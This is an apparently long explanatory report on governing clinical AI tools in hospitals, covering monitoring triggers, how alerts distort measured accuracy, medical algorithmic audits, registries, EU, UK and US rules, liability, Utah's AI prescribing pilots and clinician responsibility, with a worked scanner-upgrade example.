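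*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example monitoring plan. Staff review calibration and the AUROC for different patient groups every quarter, and they revalidate the model if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC drops below 0.72. Fixed triggers are useful because they commit the hospital to act before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result, but they can also go off by chance. If each quarter's data included 50 cases among 2,500 patients, a model with a true, unchanging AUROC of 0.75 would measure below 0.72 about once a year on average, and a hospital that raised the alarm each time would soon stop paying attention.

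One remedy is a cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control. The team adds up each period's shortfall against the expected result and acts when the total passes a limit. Better results later can offset a single bad quarter, but a run of slightly bad quarters keeps raising the total.

A trigger also needs a named person with the authority to act on it. Vendors offer limited help, since only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after release, according to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*.

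### When alerts change the outcome

As with entries in a system biography, a timely alert can look like a false alarm because staff prevented the outcome it predicted. This can greatly affect measured accuracy. In the hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help, the tool raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones. Suppose staff now treat everyone with an alert, and the treatment works in half of the patients who need it.

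| | Nobody acts on alerts | Staff treat every patient with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Patients without an alert who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |

Because the alerts spared 40 patients the predicted outcome, the tool appears to perform much worse. If treatment prevented the outcome in every patient with an alert, the tool's apparent sensitivity would be zero. Negative predictive value is unaffected because the alerts did not change the care of patients without one.

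*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) showed the same effect in simulations. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a tool that was saving lives. It might also retrain the tool on the new records, in which treated high-risk patients often do well, and the tool could then learn to rate such patients as low-risk. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk had learned from records of this kind.

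Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection once staff have ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this might have inflated their results. The effect was probably modest, because they found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, and the old version had already been sending alerts at every site.

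Ansari and colleagues compare several remedies, and each has a price.

| Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure accuracy in that group | Some patients go without a useful alert |
| Track deaths or other outcomes instead of accuracy | Outcomes also change with the seasons, with other treatments and with staff who ignore the tool |
| Add the treatment to the model as an input | Treated patients are often sicker, so the model may rate treatment itself as a risk |
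| Use a cumulative sum chart adapted to the problem | It detects a change but not its size, and one version works less well the more clinicians trust the tool |
| Estimate what would have happened without the alerts | The estimate needs a reliable figure for the effect of treatment |

The random group gives the clearest answer, but the example above shows how it could harm patients. To collect 113 cases when 10% of patients have the condition, the hospital would have to withhold alerts from about 1,130 patients. Around 45 of them would deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it. That may be acceptable for a new tool of unproven value, as in a clinical trial, but it becomes hard to defend once the tool is part of normal care.

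Ansari and colleagues prefer the last remedy. They let CE stand for the tool's effect on how many patients deteriorate. In the example, the rate falls from 10% to 6%, so CE is −0.04. Alerts go to 17% of patients, and the corrected figures are

positive predictive value = observed value − CE / share with an alert = 0.235 + 0.04 / 0.17 = 0.47

sensitivity = 1 − (share who deteriorate without an alert) / (observed rate − CE) = 1 − 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.80

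These match the true values. CE is hard to estimate because the hospital never observes the 10%. The researchers would calculate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients have received it since the tool was introduced. If the hospital thought the treatment half as effective as it is, its estimate of CE would be −0.02, and the corrected positive predictive value would be 35% instead of 47%. Doctors tend to treat the patients they are most worried about, so estimates of a treatment's effect from ordinary records are often wrong.

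The method recovered the true figures in the simulations, but the researchers have not yet shown that it works in a hospital. It applies only to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, which excludes Epic's sepsis model because that produces a new score every 15 minutes. It also assumes that clinicians respond only to alerts. For now, a hospital with such a tool probably does best to report the raw figures with a warning and compare them with the results of its silent trial, when it could last measure accuracy without this interference.

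### The medical algorithmic audit

Monitoring can show that something has changed, but it seldom shows why. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Xiaoxuan Liu and co-authors, 2022) sets out a method for investigating the cause. It adapts a general procedure for auditing algorithms to the way hospitals already study accidents. Procter and colleagues cite this kind of audit as one of the uses a system biography should support.

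1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the system is for, who should benefit and what harm it might do. Here the purpose is to move urgent films up the queue, and the main harm is a collapsed lung left at the bottom.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the clinical pathway, the people in it and the parts of the software, and list the ways in which each could fail. They then rank these using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that typically scores each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to notice. A missed collapsed lung would rank high on severity, and also on difficulty of noticing if the night staff read only the flagged films.
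3. **Collecting artefacts.** They gather the evidence, including the statement of intended use, descriptions of the training data, earlier test results, the model itself and the hospital's own data.
4. **Testing.** They look for errors in three ways. In exploratory error analysis, they go through the wrong outputs and look for something the cases have in common. In subgroup testing, they measure performance separately for groups such as women or patients with a chest drain. In adversarial testing, they change the inputs on purpose, for example by darkening the image, to find out what makes the output fail.
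5. **Reflection.** They weigh the risks they have found and recommend changes to the software or to its use, such as a warning about films with chest drains.
6. **Post-audit.** Developers and users follow up the recommendations, keep reporting errors to each other and plan the next audit.

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network trained to detect the collapse can learn to recognise the drain instead. It would then do well on average but fail on the untreated patients who need it most. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, but someone who looked through 20 missed cases and noticed that none had a drain would probably work it out.

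El Arab and colleagues describe a case from Lauren Oakden-Rayner's research. A fracture-detection system had excellent overall discrimination, but an audit found failures in patients with abnormal bones and joints, and the alert threshold was not stable in new data.

If auditors compare 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level, they should expect about one apparent failure by chance, even when the tool works equally well for everyone. Small subgroups cause the opposite error, because a serious weakness in a group with eight cases may not reach significance. Auditors can reduce both problems by choosing the main groups in advance from the mapping stage and treating unexpected results as leads to check on new data.

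The method also needs people who understand both the software and the ward, and access to a model that the vendor may regard as a trade secret. Liu and co-authors make developers and users jointly responsible for auditing. This is sensible because the developer knows the training data and the hospital knows the patients, but it gives the developer a say in how its own product is examined.

### Registries and logs

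Few hospitals see enough cases to detect a drop in sensitivity quickly on their own. Ten hospitals of the same size could together collect 113 cases in about a month, where one would need a year. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, for this purpose. Participating sites submit their imaging AI's outputs and information from the radiologists' reports, and can compare their results with those of other sites.

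Like the Danish clinic's figures, such a registry measures agreement between the software and the radiologist, so it counts a small bleed that both miss as a success. If the radiologist saw the AI's output first, the report may agree with it for that reason. Registries are better at showing when one site's results have moved away from the others', perhaps because of a new scanner. Pooled averages could hide such differences, so a registry has to report each site separately. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needed a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. Sites can be compared without sharing patient records. Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis at each health system and pooled only the results.

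The European Union's AI Act will require makers to design systems that keep some of the necessary records. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace situations that create risks and monitor the system in use. Makers and the organisations that use the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These requirements, like the Act's documentation duties, do not yet apply to medical devices.

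The Act's logging duties fall short of what validation requires. The Act specifies log contents in detail only for certain biometric identification systems and leaves them more open for medical software. It does not require logs to include the patient's outcome or the clinician's reason. The six-month minimum retention period is also too short for some diseases, because a cancer that screening missed may be found a year or two later. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would know that it had missed the cancer, but not what the software had shown the reader.

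## Governance procedures

A hospital's logs are useful only if someone reads them and has the authority to act on them. Governance assigns authority and duty over a system, including who approves it, who owns it once it is running, who monitors its performance, who may pause or withdraw it, and who answers to patients.

Hospitals rarely overlook approval, because buying software requires a signature, but the other roles are easier to leave vague. Suppose an analyst notices in March that a sepsis tool's alerts have become much less reliable. She cannot switch it off, so she emails the IT department, which runs the servers but can't judge the clinical risk. IT forwards the message to the head of the emergency department, who never asked for the tool and assumes the quality committee is dealing with it. The committee doesn't meet until May, so the bad alerts continue for two months even though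 everyone has behaved reasonably.

Authority over an AI tool and accountability for its use can also fall to different people. A doctor may have to answer for decisions made with a tool she did not choose and cannot adjust, while the manager who chose it may never have to explain its mistakes to a patient.

### One tool from request to retirement

Duke University's health system, where Sepsis Watch runs, has had a formal procedure for overseeing prediction models since 2021. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, which by then covered 52 models. A model moves from development to silent evaluation, then to a limited test of its effectiveness, and finally to general use. Reviewers examine the evidence before each move.

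Suppose a hospital with a similar procedure receives a request from a radiologist for software that flags bleeding on head scans.

| Step | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Is there a problem that this software could solve? | How long urgent scans wait now, and why |
| Paper review | Is the tool worth testing here? | Regulatory clearance, the maker's results by age and scanner, security checks, contract terms |
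| Silent trial | Does it work on this hospital's scans? | Sensitivity and false alarms on local scans, against a target set beforehand |
| Pilot | Do staff use it as intended? | Waiting times for urgent scans, staff behaviour at night, complaints |
| General use | Should every shift have it? | Pilot results, trained staff, a named owner, a monitoring plan |
| Regular review | Continue, change or pause? | Monitoring data, incident reports, tests after each update |
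| Retirement | Should the hospital withdraw it? | Poor results, a better alternative, the end of the contract |

Rejecting an AI tool takes the least work when it is first requested. For example, if radiologists already read urgent scans within ten minutes and the delay is in getting patients to the scanner, software that speeds up reading would not fix the delay.

The decision after the silent trial is harder. Suppose the committee asked for a sensitivity of 90%, and the tool finds 84 of the first 100 bleeds. The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 90%, so the tool probably misses the target, though it might just meet it. The committee could extend the trial or turn the tool down. If it accepts 84% after seeing this result, the target has not served as a test.

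Before a tool goes into general use, the hospital should name an owner for it, perhaps a radiologist with paid time for the job. The owner needs to be able to switch the tool off without waiting for a meeting. Restarting it should be harder, because by then there is time to examine the evidence.

A person's power to stop the tool can weaken even if the rules don't change. If the hospital has cut its evening staff because the software sorts the queue, switching the software off would leave scans unread, so she will hesitate. The hospital therefore needs a workable fallback, and someone should test it occasionally.

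Staff also need to know when the tool is off. A disabled tool shows no flags, which to a tired doctor looks the same as a scan with no bleed. When the hospital retires the software, it should tell everyone who used it and keep the records, because a patient may complain years later.

### What hospitals do in practice

Many hospitals carry out only some of these procedures. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*. About 65% used AI or predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had tested them locally for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances, and those that belonged to a larger health system, were more likely to test their models locally.

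A federal analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and nobody checked how thorough the testing was. A hospital that compared 50 predictions with 50 charts could give the same answer as one that had run a six-month silent trial.

Between March 2024 and March 2025, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson interviewed 22 people from 15 institutions about AI in radiology departments for *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (2025). Half were in the US and half in the UK. Sixteen were radiologists or radiation oncology specialists, and the others were researchers, people from industry and a former regulator.

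Governance varied widely in both the UK and the US, even though the UK has a national health service. England paid for stroke-detection software across its hospitals in 2020, but how well each hospital managed it depended on local money and expertise. One American physicist said their hospital was still writing its policy and had none in active use. An American radiologist said tools arrived so gradually that a department could end up with five of them and no real tracking of quality for any.

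Motivated staff had started many of the committees, often as volunteers, and some hospitals relied on medical students or trainee doctors. Members disagreed about how much power a committee should have. One described a committee that rarely rejected tools and instead asked people to document or justify them better, partly because colleagues might bypass a committee that refused too often. Others saw their committee as a gateway that every tool had to pass. A committee needs a veto to stop a bad purchase, but the veto achieves little if departments buy software without asking.

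Hospitals also had trouble getting the evidence they needed. A UK radiologist said procurement rules required staff to score vendors' evidence, with no real way to test each product on the hospital's own data. Several participants had met manufacturers reluctant to offer a trial period. One clinical scientist had spoken to a radiologist who thought a CE mark, the European sign that a product meets legal requirements, meant the software would work on local patients.

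The largest gap was in monitoring. Some participants thought it was each department's job, and others wanted a national or independent body to do it. One radiologist said their hospital had too few resources for monitoring and trusted vendors to report how their products performed. A clinical scientist saw little point in planning until people agreed who was responsible. Another participant said getting a tool approved takes so much work that later monitoring becomes an afterthought.

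The interviews can't show how common each arrangement is. The researchers sought out people with experience of using or governing AI, and all but one of the American participants from hospitals worked at academic medical centres. These centres have more staff and money than most hospitals, so small hospitals probably do less to govern AI.

### Guidelines and certificates

Several people whom Ganesh and colleagues interviewed complained that too many bodies were issuing guidance with overlapping aims. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest guidance documents, and 117 experts from 50 countries worked on it over two years. It recommends 30 practices, covering a tool's whole life from design to monitoring, under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

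The guideline is a good checklist that recommends regular audits, logs and arrangements for governance after deployment. But because it is written for use worldwide, each hospital still has to choose who will do its audits and fund their time. A hospital could agree with all 30 practices and still have nobody responsible for any of them. Expert agreement on the guideline also isn't evidence that following it reduces accidents.

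In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, issued guidance in September 2025 with CHAI, the coalition behind the applied model card. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, the guidance has seven elements for hospitals: governance structures, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety problems, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. CHAI says it has nearly 3,000 member organisations. Some of them sell the tools, which is a reason to check which parties have light duties under the guidance.

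In June 2026 the Joint Commission followed with a voluntary certificate, open to US healthcare organisations (DHInsights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). The commission's leaders say it should suit small rural clinics as well as large systems (Olsen, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, 2026). The first recipient was Hackensack Meridian Health, a large system in New Jersey. It probably needed the certificate less than most, since its medical informatics chief told Healthcare Dive that it had been refining its AI governance for years.

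The law firm Hooper Lundy points out that the certificate covers an organisation's governance, not its software. A certified hospital could still be using a weak sepsis model, but it should have someone responsible for finding that out, which approval of the model itself would not guarantee.

In December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme that will examine how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. Ten pilot sites will start in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

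Hospitals also need to know about each other's AI failures. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network can work only if staff recognise AI errors. A doctor who followed a wrong output may report a missed diagnosis without mentioning the software.

### The law in Europe

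The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the makers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. A hospital will have to follow the maker's instructions and monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the system is creating a risk, it must suspend use and tell the maker. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The maker must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

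Authority is the hardest item on that list to provide. A night nurse who needs a consultant's permission to ignore an alert lacks that authority, however well the hospital has trained her.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Act, passed in 2024, set August 2027 as the start date for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest.

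The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has rules on medical devices and clinical safety. Makers of AI devices must register them with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Since June 2025, makers selling in Great Britain have had to monitor devices in use more closely and report serious incidents sooner.

NHS organisations in England follow a safety standard called DCB0160 when they introduce health software, and a companion standard, DCB0129, applies to the software's makers. DCB0160 comes closer than the other rules described here to naming a responsible person, because each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. The officer keeps a hazard log and signs off a written safety case before the software goes live. For the bleed detector, one hazard might be that the software fails overnight and doctors take the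 missing flags to mean that no bleeds were found. The log would record how serious this is, what the hospital has done about it, such as adding a warning banner, and who is responsible.

### Who pays for harm

A new EU directive on product liability makes it easier for patients to claim compensation from manufacturers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. When the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely. The directive covers products that manufacturers put on the market after 9 December 2026, so software that hospitals installed earlier stays under the 1985 rules.

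The term "defective" is hard to apply to a diagnostic tool. A tool with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses one bleed in ten when it works exactly as its maker described, so a patient whose bleed it missed may struggle to show that the product had a defect. She could still argue that the hospital or doctor was negligent, but national law governs those claims. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

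A hospital can also take on the maker's liability, because under the directive anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can count as its manufacturer. Retraining a model on the hospital's own patients may improve it, but the hospital's lawyers should know about the retraining because it could count as such a modification.

English law has changed less. The rules on product liability date from 1987, and it is unclear whether they cover software on its own. If NHS hospital staff are negligent, the hospital trust normally pays the damages through a state-run scheme, but a doctor may still have to answer to her professional regulator.

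### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has tested ways to govern software that acts before a doctor reviews the case. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a state regulator to relax a rule temporarily for one company. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face, then the AI recommends a treatment and weekly check-ins follow.

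The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the steps before launch in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its staff review the scope of a proposal, and outside clinicians review the risks. A working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board then gives its views, and the company revises the plan, usually several times. The regulator must sign the agreement too. The company can suggest safety benchmarks but can't set them.

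Doctors' oversight then loosens in stages. News reports, which draw on the company's account, describe different stages from those on the state's website. According to the website, a second physician is required at the start, and reviews become less frequent later.

| Stage | News reports | State's website |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
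| 2 | For about 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% every month, plus every case with an adverse event or a disagreement |

The news version comes from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and KSL's report largely matches it. Other outlets report that the second stage ends at the 500th patient overall. The state's website is probably the better guide to the rules, since the state sets them, but it describes this type of pilot in general, and the signed agreement is what binds the company. The difference in stage 1 matters because having two independent reviewers can show how often doctors disagree with each other.

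The number of patients limits which errors the reviews can find. If an error occurs at a true rate p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n patients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes the reviewing physician recognises every error.

| True rate of the error | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
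| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

One hundred patients are enough to expose a common fault, such as a cream that is routinely too strong, but far too few to expose a rare one. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%.

To advance past full review, the state's rules require physicians to agree with the AI at least 95% of the time. The AI must also miss no "hard stops", which are rules that block a prescription, for example when the patient is pregnant. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. In a sample of 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 96% would still fall short of 95% about one time in five by chance, while a system with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time.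 The website refers to "hundreds of cases", and a larger sample is better. With 300 cases, the weaker system's chance of passing would drop to well under 1%.

A physician can also agree with the AI when both are wrong. If the physician sees the AI's recommendation before forming a view, some of the agreement may be deference, as in the experiments where doctors saw the AI's diagnosis first. The physician works from the same photographs and answers as the AI, so if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, both will miss it. The weekly check-ins may catch some of these problems, because they show what happened to the patient.

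The last stage is the weakest at detecting harm. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are harmful, a random 10% sample would contain none of the ten about 35% of the time. If agreement fell from 96% to 92%, physicians would need to review about 230 prescriptions to have an 80% chance of noticing. At a 10% sampling rate, the AI would have issued about 2,300 prescriptions by then. Reviewing all adverse events helps only if patients report them.

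These limits are tolerable for acne creams because the pilot's narrow scope protects patients more than the reviews do, but they would be alarming for insulin. The AI can prescribe only approved topical treatments, and only to adults without severe acne. The office says it requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm, which is a sensible rule. A clean result from this pilot would not be evidence about riskier drugs.

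The pilot may need more than the state's approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor, noted in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration had to review it before launch. The office says that its agreements do not interfere with the agency's authority, but this does not answer her question.

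### Who could stop it

If a severe adverse event or critical failure occurs in a pilot of this kind, the company must report it within 24 hours. Automatic prescribing then pauses, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The office can also end an agreement at any time, for any reason. These powers are strong on paper, but an earlier Utah pilot shows that it matters who holds them.

In that pilot, software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they went out and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. On 20 April 2026 the Medical Licensing Board sent a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges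 State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The pilot continued. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that early results suggested the software mostly matched physicians' judgement, but that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the state had started an independent evaluation.

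The state also tightened the terms by removing two drugs from Doctronic's list and requiring 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medications, rather than 250 in total, to move to the next phase. The second change was an improvement because lists in the Utah pilots run to as many as 200 drugs, and 250 prescriptions in total could have left some drugs with one review or none.

Most of the doctors on Utah's physician licensing board wanted the pilot stopped, but they could only advise. The office, whose aims include fostering innovation, and the regulator that had signed the agreement had the power to stop it. The office calls its exchange with the board a strength of the system, and the new conditions give that claim reasonable support. But a body that has approved a project has a reason to keep it going. A hospital has the same problem if only the committee that bought a tool can withdraw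 it. A simple remedy is to give a safety officer outside the committee the power to withdraw it too.

### The clinician in the loop

Most of these arrangements end with a clinician who reviews the output and signs off on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that this review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. They describe a doctor examining a thyroid by ultrasound who sees a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she follows the AI, the patient may have unnecessary treatment. If she overrides it, she must document and justify her decision, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

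The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest the accident takes the blame for a system they barely control. Almost everyone Ganesh and colleagues interviewed thought the clinician using an AI tool has final responsibility for the patient's outcome. Some gave legal liability or professional duty as the reason, and others said vendors would not accept the responsibility.

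In Utah's acne pilot, every prescription is issued under a human physician's name and licence. In the last stage, doctors may check as little as 10% of prescriptions, so up to 90% could carry the name of a physician who never reviewed them. The state protects patients by requiring companies to insure themselves against AI errors and preventing them from broadly disclaiming liability for harm, but physicians are less well protected.

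Senior doctors who supervise junior colleagues already answer for work they have not seen, which makes them a useful comparison for physicians who supervise software. But a senior doctor can question trainees, teach them and limit what they do alone. Physicians have similar control over software only if the company lets them see the software's errors, change its limits and stop it.

The objection is strongest when the clinician's signature is meant as a safety check. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians who saw biased predictions became less accurate, and heat maps barely helped. A hospital that counts on its doctors to catch the software's errors is relying on something they often can't do. Clinicians should still be responsible for some things, but it makes more sense to give each duty to whoever can prevent the failure it covers.

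| Failure | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The software marked an obvious artery and the clinician treated it as a tumour | The clinician |
| The maker knew of poor results on one type of scanner and did not disclose them | The maker |
| The hospital copied an alert threshold from a hospital with different patients | The committee that approved the tool |
| Accuracy fell after an update and nobody checked | The tool's owner, or the managers who gave her no time for the job |
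| The clinician had 30 seconds to review each output | The managers who set the workload |

Real cases will often involve more than one row, and the maker and the hospital will each have an interest in blaming the other. Good records, including records of how much time staff had, help settle such disputes.

Hospitals could also change documentation rules that favor agreeing with the AI. In the thyroid example, the doctor has to justify her decision only if she disagrees with the AI, so agreeing is safer for her even when she thinks the AI is wrong. A hospital could ask for a short reason either way, at least for high-risk decisions, and state in its policy that a documented override is a normal part of care.

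Patients shouldn't have to work out which company or committee was at fault before anyone will speak to them. In the prostate survey mentioned earlier, men named the hospital first when asked who should be responsible, and it is the party they can find most easily. The hospital could answer to the patient and then recover costs from the maker, but only if the contract allows it, so the purchasing team has to negotiate that term before signing.

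## How the elements depend on one another

A hospital could have every element described so far, and pass a checklist inspection, but still miss a fault in its software. Its event logs and radiology reports might use different patient numbers, so that nobody can match outputs to diagnoses. The model card on file might describe last year's version. The committee might meet every quarter without seeing any monitoring data.

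Procter and colleagues call a trust architecture a configuration, which implies that each element is not only good practice but also supplies something another element needs. They spell out only some of these connections. They expect the explanations that staff consult case by case to build up into the system biography, an account of the system as a whole. They also expect auditors to search the biography for drift, and governance procedures to settle how staff add to it. The other connections follow from what each element does.

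### What each element needs

Explanations need performance data. In the skin experiments, written rationales made lay people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, so nobody can tell from a rationale when to distrust the AI. A clinic that knew its software was correct on 90% of raised moles but only 60% of flat ones could add a warning to the rationales for flat moles, or stop displaying those rationales.

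Interpreting performance data requires case records, because an alert that leads to treatment and so prevents the predicted event can look like a false alarm. If a nurse records that she gave fluids because of the alert, reviewers can at least identify the case as one where treatment may have changed the outcome.

Case records depend on documentation and governance. Nobody can spot misuse in a log without knowing the software's intended use, and staff are more likely to write candid notes if the hospital has decided who may read them.

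A hospital needs local data to supplement the documentation, because the maker's figures come from other hospitals' patients. Auditors take their criteria from the documentation and their evidence from the case records. They often also need the explanations to find the cause of a problem, since a pattern may appear only when they compare a hundred heat maps.

Governance needs audit findings and the power to act on them. Without findings, a tool's owner would have to guess whether to switch it off. If the tool has no owner, the data team can report problems but not act on them.

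These dependencies are circular, which is a problem for a new system. It has no case records, and therefore no findings on which the committee can base a decision. A silent trial avoids this problem by providing outputs and outcomes before anyone relies on the software.

Some elements are useful without the others. For example, a purchasing team can reject an unsuitable tool from its documentation, and a silent trial works without explanations.

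### A scanner upgrade

Suppose a hospital has two CT scanners, A and B, and uses software that flags bleeding on head scans and moves flagged scans up the queue. Each scanner produces 250 head scans a week, and 5% of them show a bleed. The software flags 90% of the bleeds and 4% of the normal scans. That makes about 21 flags per scanner per week, of which 54% are correct.

One evening, engineers install new image-processing software on scanner B. The pictures are sharper, but they have a faint bright band at the base of the skull, and the detector now flags 12% of scanner B's normal scans. Only 28% of the scanner's roughly 40 weekly flags are correct. Scans with real bleeds wait behind false alarms, and radiologists start to ignore the flags. With the full architecture in place, events might go as follows.

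1. **Documentation.** The maker's list of tested scanner settings does not include the new processing. If the engineers had told the detector's owner about the upgrade, she could have checked the list and tested the detector silently on scanner B first. Suppose nobody told her.
2. **Monitoring.** The data team charts each scanner's flags every week and investigates any count more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 34 or more. The chart has about an 86% chance of revealing the problem in the first week. A chart that combined the two scanners would have only about a 50% chance.
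3. **System biography.** The owner looks up scanner B's flagged scans and finds that most had no bleed. The detector's version has not changed, and several radiologists have written "bright band, not blood".
4. **Governance.** She turns off the flags for scanner B, tells every shift and informs the maker. Radiologists go back to ordering scanner B's scans by clinical urgency.
5. **Explanations.** The team looks through heat maps for 30 false alarms, and nearly all highlight the base of the skull.
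6. **Repair.** The engineers restore the old processing or the maker corrects the detector. The owner turns the flags back on only after a silent test meets the original target, and the team marks the affected weeks in the biography so that later searches leave them out.

Removing one element at a time changes the story by very different amounts.

| Element removed | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|
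| Explanations | Caught on time. The radiologists' notes still point to the base of the skull. |
| System biography | Caught on time from the linked reports. Heat maps can reveal the cause, but new staff will not learn of the episode from the record. |
| Developer documentation | Caught, but the hospital loses its chance to prevent the fault and must wait for the maker to say what it tested. |
| Data for validation and audit | Delayed for weeks or months, or lost. A radiologist who sees ten flags from scanner B in a week finds about three correct instead of five, and may put this down to luck. |
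| Governance | Seen in the first week and not fixed, because nobody has the authority to turn off the flags. |

Removing the elements one at a time suggests that data and governance are indispensable, while the others mostly save time. But this method does not show that some elements can replace each other. The notes and the heat maps both point to the base of the skull, so the team can manage with only one of them. If it lost both, it would have to find the cause from the scans alone.

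The ranking also depends on the fault. Suppose the upgrade had instead cut the share of bleeds the detector flagged from 90% to 60%. Scanner B's flags would fall from about 21 a week to 17, which is well within normal variation, and even a monthly chart would raise the alarm only about 7% of the time. If the team could compare the flags with radiologists' reports, it would see that the detector caught about 30 of the month's 50 bleeds instead of 45, and a chart of that figure would almost certainly raise the alarm. With a biased model, such as the one that predicted pneumonia from age, heat maps might provide the first clue.

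### Barriers, safety cases and stages of trust

Safety engineers have long combined several protections. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. The scanner example is similar because several elements could stop the same fault.

Barriers work best when they fail independently, though, and the elements of a trust architecture often don't. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of faults. If they are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If all three rely on the same link between outputs and diagnoses, and that link is broken 10% of the time, all three miss the same fault about 11% of the time. Connecting the elements makes them useful, but it also lets one broken part disable several others. A hospital should therefore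 keep at least one check that uses no shared data, such as a phone line for staff to report odd results.

A safety case resembles a trust architecture because it connects its parts through an argument. The writer starts with a claim, such as "this detector is acceptably safe for ordering the queue at this hospital", breaks it into smaller claims about accuracy, staff behaviour and what happens when the software is off, and gives evidence for each. This makes missing evidence easy to spot, whereas the definition of a trust architecture gives a hospital no way to judge whether it has enough of any element.

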